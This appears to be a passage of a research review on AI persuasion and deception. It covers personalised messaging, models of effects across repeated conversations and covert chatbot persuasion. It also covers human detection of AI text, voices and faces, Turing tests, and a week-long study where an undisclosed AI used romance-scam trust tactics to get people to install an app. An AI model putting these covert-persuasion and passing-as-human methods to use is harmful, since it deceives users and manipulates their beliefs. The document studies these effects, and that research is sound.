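*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported more favourable results from seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote adverts and political appeals to suit particular personality traits or moral outlooks. Twenty of the 33 effects tested were statistically significant.

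Several of the studies asked people to compare an advert for their own personality type with one for the opposite type, so the matched advert could again have looked good because the other was a bad match. The last study compared personalised adverts with generic ones instead. People who saw a personalised advert for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more than people who saw a generic one. For a pair of sneakers, the difference was about $5 and not significant.

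None of these studies measured opinions before and after a message, and participants did not have to pay the prices they named. Matz and colleagues found larger effects on ratings than on the amounts people said they would spend. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also found that people rated political adverts as more persuasive when the wording suited their personality, but these ratings, too, only measure how persuasive an advert seems.

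*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes because the two do not always go together. It describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language or personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

Teeny and Matz argue that simple demographic facts are a poor test of personalisation, and that richer psychological profiles should work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answer that demographic facts strongly shape political attitudes and are what campaigns actually have, but agree that other kinds of personalisation might succeed. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to compare how much psychologically tailored messages change opinions with how much a strong generic message does.

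### Different starting points

A persuader can also look stronger because of what happens in the comparison group. Salvi and colleagues assigned each participant a side to argue. Participants tended to move towards that side in every group except the one facing GPT-4 with a profile, so part of GPT-4's advantage may be that it prevented this shift. Listeners in the *Levers* experiments had no assigned side to defend.

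Salvi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate. A profile may matter more when the persuader has to choose a single argument than when it has nine minutes to make many.

In two experiments by Argyle and colleagues, every participant initially disagreed with the persuader. The experiments had 1,862 and 1,819 participants and covered immigration and school education. GPT-4 wrote a generic message or a customised one, or held one of two kinds of six-turn conversation. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 points, and neither customisation nor conversation had a clear advantage.

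The experiments could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have missed a gain as small as 0.43. Summaries of GPT-4's texts also show that the customised and generic messages made largely the same arguments and differed more in how they presented them.

Conversation did better in the *Levers* experiments, where it added about three points. Argyle and colleagues tested two kinds of conversation. In one, GPT-4 encouraged people to reflect but offered no arguments, which put it at a disadvantage, and it was often the least effective treatment. The other presented arguments, but in a short exchange that may have given people little more information than the single message did.

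### How much a profile could add

Profiles can help only to the extent that people respond differently to the same arguments. Suppose that half of the listeners would move 10 points for argument A and 8 for argument B, and the other half the reverse. A persuader who uses either argument on everyone gets an average of 9. A persuader who tries to match the argument to the listener gains

gain = d × (a − ½)

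where d is the difference between the better and the worse argument for each listener, and a is how often the persuader picks the better one. Here d is 2 points. If the profile lets the persuader choose correctly 70% of the time, the gain is 0.4 points, and even perfect knowledge would add only one.

Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research in which political messages had broadly similar effects on people from different backgrounds. If that is generally true, tailoring a message to someone's background adds little to its effect. A weak result for personalisation then shows little about how far people can be moved. The gain would be just as small if the tailored and untailored messages were both much more persuasive but the difference between them stayed the same.

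### How much remains after a month

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first *Levers* experiment again a month later, 36% of the effect of the first conversation with GPT-4o remained, as did 42% of the effect of the second.

Other experiments give different figures. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 at follow-up, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

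*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* includes a smaller test in which the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. They instructed the chatbot to present social media favourably to some of the participants, which moved those people's views by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.101 standard deviations, or 60% of its original size.

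Conspiracy beliefs seem to stay changed for longer than some political opinions. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that people's belief in a conspiracy theory was still lower two months after they discussed it with an AI. One possible reason is that a conspiracy theory rests on particular claims, and a person who remembers why a claim is false has a lasting reason to doubt the theory. A person's view of tax or pensions may return to what it was because they keep hearing about these subjects from news and friends.

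### Adding up repeated conversations

A simple model shows how much durability matters. Suppose each conversation adds e points, and a share r of the accumulated change survives until the next one. Just after the nth conversation, the total is

total = e × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If each conversation adds e points and a fraction r of the accumulated effect survives until the next one, the total effect approaches e / (1 − r) as the number of conversations grows. If each conversation adds 10 points, the limit is 16.7 points when 40% survives and 50 points when 80% survives.

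Even when every conversation works as well as the first, the total persuasive effect stops growing once the listener loses as much of it between conversations as the next one adds. Forgetting can therefore flatten the curve across sessions even if there is no limit on what the listener will accept.

The share of the effect that survives depends on the time between conversations. If 40% survives a month and the effect fades at a steady rate, about 81% survives a week and 97% survives a day. With daily conversations, the model predicts an eventual change of 333 points, which is impossible on a 0–100 scale.

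One missing ingredient is headroom. Suppose the listener starts at 50, and each conversation moves them a fifth of the remaining distance to 100. The first still adds 10 points, but later ones add less, and the limit becomes

limit = e / (1 − r × (1 − e/H))

where H is the headroom at the start, here 50 points.

| Share surviving until the next conversation | After 2 conversations, simple model | After 5, simple model | Limit, simple model | Limit with headroom |
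|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 11.4 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| 40% | 14.0 | 16.5 | 16.7 | 14.7 |
| 80% | 18.0 | 33.6 | 50.0 | 27.8 |
| 97% | 19.7 | 47.1 | 333.3 | 44.6 |

The simple model also leaves out growing resistance. A listener may have heard the arguments before, or may start to distrust the persuader. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. If each conversation is only 80% as effective as the last, and 80% of the accumulated change lasts until the next one, the total change peaks at 20.5 points after the fourth and fifth conversations and falls to 13.4 by the tenth.

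Trust could also grow with familiarity and make later conversations more effective. And the effect may not fade steadily. If most of it disappears within a day and the rest lasts for years, each conversation would add no more to the total effect when held daily than when held monthly. A single follow-up after a month can't distinguish this pattern from steady fading.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

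The main experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* is the closest researchers have come to measuring accumulation. Its researchers paid 3,160 American voters to use a custom chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so in passing, and only when a conversation about money, work or a similar subject gave it a natural opening.

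After eight weeks of covert persuasion, opinions had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single open conversation about basic income at the end of that period shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was growing over time.

This is good evidence that occasional hints in ordinary use achieve little, but much weaker evidence about repeated persuasion of the kind in the model, because participants were exposed to so little persuasion. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the relevant sentences totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. For people who received a covert argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than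 a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The researchers also used each person's earlier chats to predict how often the subject would come up. The third of people with the highest predictions had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the lowest, but showed no larger effect. The effect could still accumulate over repeated conversations. If it were proportional to the number of persuasive conversations, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for the experiment to detect reliably.

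The timing of the conversations suggests that forgetting played a part. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the subject in the last day before the final survey, compared with 0.059 among those who had one in the last week. However, people chose their own topics, so these groups may have differed in other ways.

Participants who received the covert treatment also showed signs of resistance. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that raised its cause more often would deliver more arguments but might lose users.

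The chatbot had an unusual amount of personal information because the researchers asked people who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their usual assistant. They did this in every group, so the experiment can't show whether the information made the chatbot more persuasive.

### Companions and advisers

Most other long trials have studied how people come to feel about a chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a Llama model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions seek a friendly relationship and others avoid one. Some versions could also see the person's previous chats.

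The friendly versions were 11 points more engaging than the distant ones at first, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. People still grew more attached to them. Memory made little difference on most measures, although participants clearly noticed it.

The trial recorded one change of belief. After a month, people who had used the friendly versions were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious than people who had used the distant ones. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no detectable difference. The effect seems to need repetition, but the single-conversation group answered a month after their conversation, by which time a temporary effect could have faded, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. Some participants discussed UK policy, but the main results concern attachment, wellbeing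 and beliefs about AI, not policy opinions.

A four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025 likewise measured loneliness and emotional dependence, not persuasion. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,400 Americans over three weeks and up to 12 conversations each to see how flattering chatbots affected their view of dealing with other people.

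Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. For one group the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, for another it had a profile from a long survey, and for the third it had no personal information. Over the five days, people in all three groups became more willing to accept the chatbot's advice, found it more competent and felt closer to it.

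After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to accept the chatbot's advice than people without personalisation, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Memory can't explain this, because the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalise its replies may be responsible. The gap narrowed over the following days, most clearly in the group with survey profiles. These results suggest that repeated contact itself can make people more receptive, at least to advice on a problem they are discussing willingly, but the same may not be true of arguments against their own views.

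*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italians, who kept the same model and topic throughout. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion. These ratings can show whether people felt as persuaded in the fourth week as in the first, but they don't measure how far opinions moved in total. The study also had no control group without AI.

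None of these trials tested the repetition model. To do so, researchers would need to randomly assign people to one, two or eight full persuasive conversations on the same issue, and measure their opinions before and after each conversation. The change during a conversation would give e, and the change between conversations would give r.

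## Deception that people cannot detect

A test of deception can stop measuring improvement much sooner than a test of persuasion. People who can't tell lies from truths score at chance, usually 50%, and a more skilful liar can't lower their score any further.

### How well people detect human lies

Even before AI, people detected lies only slightly better than chance. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who judged, without special training or equipment, whether strangers were lying. On average, they were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe speakers.

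In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 statements. The average of those 656 judgements has a margin of error of almost four percentage points, so a study of that size could barely have distinguished an ordinary liar from one whose lies people cannot detect.

Professional experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than other people. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) concluded that the signs of lying are weak, and that people rarely look for the wrong ones.

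People who can only read a chatbot's text miss little that would help them detect a lie. Bond and DePaulo found that people detected lies about as well from a written transcript as from a recording with sound and picture. With silent video, they were right only 50.5% of the time.

### What a small change in accuracy can hide

Signal detection theory is a way to measure how well people can tell two things apart. Suppose that every statement gives the listener some impression of dishonesty, and that lies give a stronger impression on average than truths. If the impressions from lies and truths form two overlapping bell curves of the same width, the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime").

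The listener calls a statement a lie if the impression is stronger than some threshold. An unbiased listener puts the threshold halfway between the two centres and is right with probability

accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Accuracy of 54% means a d′ of about 0.2. If a better liar halves d′ to 0.1, accuracy falls only to 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 9,800 judgements of each liar. The same halving is much easier to detect when people start out with a clearer view of the lie:

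| d′ at first | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after d′ halves | Judgements needed of each liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 84% | 69% | 120 |
| 1.0 | 69% | 60% | 410 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 1,600 |
| 0.2 | 54% | 52% | 9,800 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 51% | 39,000 |

These numbers assume that the judgements are independent. If many people judge the same few lies, researchers will usually need more.

Most listeners are biased towards believing people, so researchers calculate d′ from two separate rates:

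d′ = z(share of lies called lies) − z(share of truths called lies)

where z is the inverse of Φ. Bond and DePaulo's averages of 47% and 39% give 0.20. When they calculated d′ separately for each group of judges, the mean was 0.24, which allows at most 54.8% accuracy.

Both rates matter because a liar can escape detection either by making lies harder to tell from truths, which lowers d′, or by making the listener more trusting in general. A more trusting listener accepts more lies and more truths, while d′ stays the same. If a study reports only how many lies people caught, readers can't tell which of these happened.

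### AI text, voices and faces

Most people detect AI text little better than they detect human lies. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether AI had written personal self-descriptions and were right 50–52% of the time. In another study, readers judging poems were right 46.6% of the time. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

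*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) tested news text from six families of models and concluded that people could not distinguish it from human writing, whatever the model's size. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because the study collected only 2,318 judgements, fewer than 400 per family on average. With yes-or-no answers, samples of that size reliably reveal only differences of about ten percentage points or more, so some models could have been much better than others at imitating human writing without the study detecting it.

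People can still detect some AI voices. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners correctly identified AI voices about 60% of the time, but thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), many studies report accuracy between 60% and 80%. In one exception, people recognised the clone of a professor they knew only 37% of the time.

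A result for scam calls is harder to interpret. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports accuracy of 37.5% but a d′ of about zero. If half the recordings were AI, a d′ of zero should have given about 50% accuracy.

There is better evidence that people can do worse than chance with faces. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, showed people 80 real photographs and 80 faces made by the image generator StyleGAN3. Ordinary viewers identified only about 30% of the artificial faces, and their average d′ was close to −0.5. A negative d′ means that the artificial faces looked more real than the real ones. One possible reason Gray and colleagues mention is that generators tend to produce average-looking faces that seem familiar.

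*AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) found the same pattern with images from ChatGPT. People correctly identified 62% of the real photographs but only 20% of the artificial images. The pattern does not yet clearly extend to AI voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) found that people did not generally judge them more human than real voices.

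### Picking the human in a conversation

A Turing test checks whether a machine can pass as a person in a text conversation. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each judge chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The 284 participants were students or members of an online panel, and the researchers analysed 1,023 games.

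Some of the models also had instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The researchers repeated the experiment with 205 people and 15-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. The table shows how often judges picked the AI as the human.

| AI | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
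| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

If GPT-4.5 had been a perfect copy of a person, judges would have picked it as the human half the time. It could do better because the judges compared each partner with their own idea of how people and AI behave. If their impressions of people and of the AI follow bell curves with the same spread, the formula for OpenAI's percentile scores applies here, and a score of 73% implies that GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the real people by almost 0.9 standard deviations.

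The researchers chose the persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. The real people had no similar coaching, and the researchers suggest that these people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had played the same role. Judges' expectations of AI also affected their choices, and some picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

An AI that scores above 50% can therefore still be distinguishable from a person. A judge who reversed every choice would have been right 73% of the time against GPT-4.5. The judges were responding to a real difference but misinterpreting it, and the same model's score could fall if people learned what that difference meant.

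When judges talk to only one partner, the AI's score should be compared with how often judges call real people human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) found that judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people human 67% of the time. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.34, so judges could distinguish GPT-4 from people slightly, despite the paper's title.

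### Why the results vary between conversations

In other tests, AI doesn't always pass as human. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people were right about who was human and who was AI 72% of the time, and their accuracy had no clear link to model size. The AI participants wrote messages more than three times as long as people's, which may have made them easier to identify. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time.

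In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people shown human and simulated group discussions picked the real one 61% of the time. Accuracy was not significantly higher for longer discussions, and was close to chance for those with 16 posts.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed in Finnish, where the researchers had expected judges to do better than chance. The final verdict was correct in 47% of games, wrong in 44% and undecided in the rest. But passing means that researchers failed to find a difference, which is more likely in a small study, and this one had only 36 games. If judges could identify the AI 60% of the time, a study of that size would show a significant result only about a quarter of the time.

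People may also miss differences between human and AI text that language models can detect. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models pairs of dialogues and asked which one was between two humans. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 78% of the time. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the newest models can identify the human or AI author of a single text. An AI whose text ordinary readers can't distinguish from human writing may still have plenty of room to become more humanlike.

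### Passing as human and being believed

An AI that passes as human has created one false belief, about what it is, but it may or may not be able to make people believe other false claims. Passing as human doesn't guarantee that ability, since a human fraudster can fail to sell a worthless investment. It may also be unnecessary, since a chatbot clearly labeled as AI might convince someone that the same investment is safe.

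Researchers can measure a deceiver's effect by asking listeners whether they believe the false claim and comparing their answers with those of people who never heard the deceiver. If 30% of the comparison group and 50% of the listeners falsely believe that an investment is safe, the deceiver has raised belief by 20 points. A better deceiver could raise it by up to 70 points. Because this measure doesn't ask people to sort lies from truths, it can still detect better deception when they would do no better than chance at sorting them.

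It also avoids warning people that they might hear a lie. Judges in a Turing test know that one of their partners is an AI and look for it throughout the conversation, whereas someone chatting with a new acquaintance usually has no reason to.

### A week with an undisclosed AI

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked volunteers to text each of two new partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. The researchers didn't tell them that one partner was an AI, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The AI made small typing errors, waited before replying and went offline at night. Both partners followed a trust-building plan based on romance scammers' methods.

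The 22 people who finished the study trusted the AI more than the human partner. A few had suspected it was an AI, but nearly all of them changed their minds. One participant believed its explanation that it was typing between work projects. When it forgot someone's name, its apology for being forgetful was accepted.

At the end, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. The paper attributes this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once you know it. Hindsight could explain why people felt the signs had been obvious, but it doesn't easily explain how they picked the right partner. They could apparently tell the two apart after a week, but had not been asking themselves whether either one was an AI.

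Longer contact is a promising test for AI that passes in short conversations. With human lies, Bond and DePaulo found that judges were 55.9% accurate when they had previous exposure to the speaker and 52.3% accurate when they didn't. This more than doubles d′, a measure of how well judges tell lies from truths, from about 0.11 to 0.30. A week of chat gives people much more evidence, but 22 participants are too few for a precise estimate. The 15-minute Turing games showed no such improvement.

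### Action taken on a false belief

The same study measured whether trust led to action. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human with 18%. The share of people who comply can keep rising with a deceiver's skill until it reaches 100%, unlike a measure based on guesses about who is human.

The comparison was not entirely fair, because the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and they gave different excuses. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending money to a scammer. People might have installed the app even if they had known their partner was an AI. To measure the deception's effect, researchers would need another group who had the same conversations with an AI that was open about its identity. If 46% of the deceived group and 40% of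 the informed group installed the app, the false belief would account for only six percentage points.

### Judges who know what to look for

More skilled judges can also extend the range that a detection test measures. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked people to judge whether non-fiction articles of up to about 1,000 words were written by AI or by humans. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, and about 52% of the human ones. Five people who often used the models this way flagged 93% of the AI articles and only 4% of the human ones. Their d′ was about 3.2, compared with about 0.1 for the inexperienced group.

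Across 300 articles, the majority vote of the five experienced judges was wrong only once. Their individual scores varied by model, and one judge caught 87% of the articles by GPT-4o but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer reasoning model. Inexperienced readers were already close to guessing with GPT-4o, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall when a model was harder to detect.

The researchers found one exceptional judge and then recruited four people with similar backgrounds, so the five were not typical of everyone who uses AI for writing. Jones and Bergen found that frequent chatbot users did no better than other participants in their Turing test. Short, casual messages may contain fewer of the stock phrases and sentence patterns that the five readers noticed in articles.

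Brief training helps people detect some artificial media. Gray and colleagues spent about five minutes showing people common flaws in artificial faces, such as an extra middle tooth, and giving them practice with feedback. Trained ordinary viewers had a d′ close to zero, compared with about −0.5 for a separate untrained group. For super-recognisers, people with exceptional ability to recognise faces, d′ was 0.02 without training and 0.74 with it.

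Training people to detect AI voices may fail if they can't use the differences they perceive. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how people's brains responded to AI voices but didn't make their answers more accurate. Brain responses could therefore reveal a difference between two AI voices that doesn't show up in listeners' guesses.

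### Confidence, bets and time to discovery

With text from o1-pro, the experienced judges' average confidence fell to 4.21 out of 5, from between 4.38 and 4.48 in the three earlier rounds. Their majority vote was still almost perfect, so confidence gave a clearer sign than accuracy that the task had become harder.

But confidence is useful only if people are more confident when they are right. The inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.03 but did little better than guessing. Aamodt and Custer found no significant relationship between confidence and accuracy in detecting human lies. Asking people to bet money on each answer might encourage more careful judgements. This is largely untested for AI deception, and Jones and Bergen suggest future Turing tests should offer incentives.

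Another measure is how long a deception lasts before the person discovers it. Suppose that people have a 2% chance of recognising one AI in each minute of conversation and a 1% chance of recognising another. After five minutes, about 10% will have recognised the first and 5% the second, a difference that a small study could easily miss. But it will take 34 minutes for half of them to recognise the first and 69 minutes for half to recognise the second. Researchers would also need to record how often people wrongly accuse a human partner, because someone who suspects everyone will discover every AI quickly.

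The Finnish Turing test came close to this by asking judges for a verdict about five times per game. Its researchers counted the correct verdicts, but that count doesn't show when each judge recognised the AI. If the games were longer and researchers recorded when judges changed their minds, the same method could compare two models that both pass a five-minute test.

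## Prior beliefs and the willingness to listen

The end of an answer scale limits only test scores, but people's existing beliefs and their suspicion of persuaders could also limit real campaigns and frauds. So could a lack of interest, although experiments largely remove that obstacle by paying people to take part.

### The most an honest persuader can achieve

One limit follows from probability theory. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the correct verdict. At first, both think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge will convict if the evidence raises this to at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows these choices and uses Bayes' rule, the standard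 formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Without an investigation, the judge would always acquit. A perfect investigation would reveal the truth about every defendant, and the judge would convict 30% of them. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a test that, among 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that only half of these 60 people are guilty, but 50% is just enough to convict, so the conviction rate is 60%.

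No honest investigation can achieve more. A result can raise or lower the judge's belief, but averaged over all the possible results, that belief must equal the starting one. Let c be the chance of conviction. The judge's belief is at least 0.5 after any result that leads to conviction and at least 0 after any other, so

0.3 = average belief ≥ 0.5 × c

and c can be at most 0.6. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) reaches the same answer with a graph of the prosecutor's success against the judge's belief. Success is 0 below a belief of 0.5 and 1 from there on. The lowest concave curve that covers this step rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as belief goes from 0 to 0.5, and its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

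For any decision of this kind,

highest chance of success = starting belief / belief needed to act

up to a maximum of 100%. If the judge started at 5%, the prosecutor could win at most 10% of cases. If the judge started at 30% but demanded 90% certainty, the most would be 33%. Greater skill would not help a prosecutor who had already reached the limit, so a graph of success against skill would go flat there even with a perfect test.

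The formula covers only persuasion by information. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor cannot pay the judge or change what the judge gains from each verdict. A chatbot that persuades a lonely user by threatening to end their friendship is outside the theory, because the threat changes what the user stands to lose.

### Concealed evidence

The judge must also understand where the evidence came from. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal a result, and Kamenica (2019), reviewing later work, considers only people "who understand how information is generated".

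Suppose instead that the prosecutor secretly repeats the test whenever the first result favours the defendant, and reports only the second. If the two results are independent, the chance that an innocent defendant appears guilty rises from 3/7 to

1 − (4/7)² = 0.67

and the conviction rate rises from 60% to 77%. The judge still believes that half of the convicted defendants are guilty, but the true share is 39%. With enough secret repeats, or an invented result, the prosecutor could win almost every case.

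A judge who discovered the trick would stop convicting on this evidence, because 39% is below the 50% required. Deception therefore removes the limit only while it stays hidden. This makes people's poor record at detecting lies matter more, since a deceiver can exploit it even if its honest arguments are no better than anyone else's.

### Why people resist persuasion

Psychologists assume people are less consistent than the judge. Chaiken (1980) explained that much persuasion research assumed a speaker, message or audience could affect opinions only through the two steps in McGuire's model, reception (taking in the message) and yielding (accepting it). If 1% of people read a message and a fifth of those accept it, the message changes 0.2% of minds. Even if every reader accepted it, it would change only 1%, because the other 99% never read it.

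The political scientist John Zaller added prior opinion to this account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People who follow politics closely hear the most messages but are best at recognising and rejecting those that conflict with their loyalties, while people who pay little attention hear fewer messages but accept a larger share of them. Zaller also argued that people answer survey questions from whatever considerations come to mind most easily. A chatbot could therefore raise agreement temporarily just by making its arguments easy to recall, which would help explain why much of the effect is often gone a month later.

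Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than they seem. He thinks humans evolved to check what others tell them against what they already believe, to judge the reasons they hear and to consider whether the speaker has something to gain. Propaganda would then work mostly on people already inclined to agree. But Mercier also expects people to accept good reasons, so his account does not imply a fixed limit on persuasion. A persuader with better evidence should do better, as AI has done in experiments.

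Elections provide a large body of evidence from outside the laboratory. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments and ran nine more. In both sets, campaign contact had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose in a general election. Contact did persuade voters when a candidate had unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters. Contact long before election day also had an effect if researchers measured it immediately, but that effect faded.

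Some people may be persuadable even when the average effect is zero, so a persuader can sometimes gain more by choosing the right listeners than by improving the argument. A brief by Kalla and Broockman (2017) describes how Working America, a labour organisation, ran early experiments to learn which voters responded to its canvassers. In one state, using those results to decide whom to visit produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls, experience and intuition.

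### Larger effects in conversations with AI

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could change how people vote, which campaigns struggle to do. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Vargiu and Nai's accompanying commentary in *Nature*, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). Lin's team told the model to be respectful, rely on facts and adapt its case to each person's stated preferences.

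The conversations raised support for the candidate the model argued for by about 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. The 3.9-point shift that Bailey and Torres described among likely Trump voters comes from this experiment. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before national elections in Canada and Poland. They also ran one in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effect was more than ten points.

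Vargiu and Nai compare Lin and colleagues' results with political advertising, which they say realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. They cite Kalla and Broockman for this, whose best estimate is zero. The units also differ, because the results are in points of support, not votes. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 contributes a three-point change to the average, but will almost certainly still vote for Trump. Lin and colleagues' effect is larger than the average for political adverts on comparable scales, but this does not show how many votes it would change.

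The experiment also measured support soon after a conversation, when ordinary campaign contact sometimes works too. Even so, AI's results are evidence that it can change some political views. Hackenburg and colleagues found much larger effects on policy questions in their contest between AI and human experts. The smaller effect for presidential candidates fits Zaller's account, because people already knew a lot about Harris and Trump and had strong loyalties. Everyone in the experiment was listening, so inattention can't explain the difference.

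According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. If they had behaved like the judge and correctly anticipated how good the AI's arguments would be, their average support should have stayed about the same whichever candidate the AI backed. Instead, support rose for Harris in one group and for Trump in the other. The comparison is loose because support for a candidate isn't a probability, but people may have underestimated how good a case an AI can make for either side.

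### Arguing back

Listeners can defend their views by thinking of counterarguments. *Competence, counterarguing, and attitude change* (1969) proposed that people's competence affects persuasion by changing how much they argue back, and probably not by changing how much of the message they take in.

People seem to use this defence less against AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes a series of studies with S. Jung in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more.

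In pilot studies, people said an AI was harder to persuade than a person. Many thought it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in its code, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. Because they were not trying to persuade it, they had less reason to find the flaws in its arguments.

The same model wrote the replies for both groups, so the difference must come from what people believed about their partner. But few people care deeply about when to exercise, so the result may not extend to political loyalties. Boissin and colleagues found that conversations with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human.

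The finding complicates rules that require chatbots to identify themselves. According to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people in the first message if they are texting a virtual assistant. Some people may then stop replying, but those who continue could become easier to persuade. A message that also names the campaign might restore their suspicion, since people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased.

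### Campaign calls and texts

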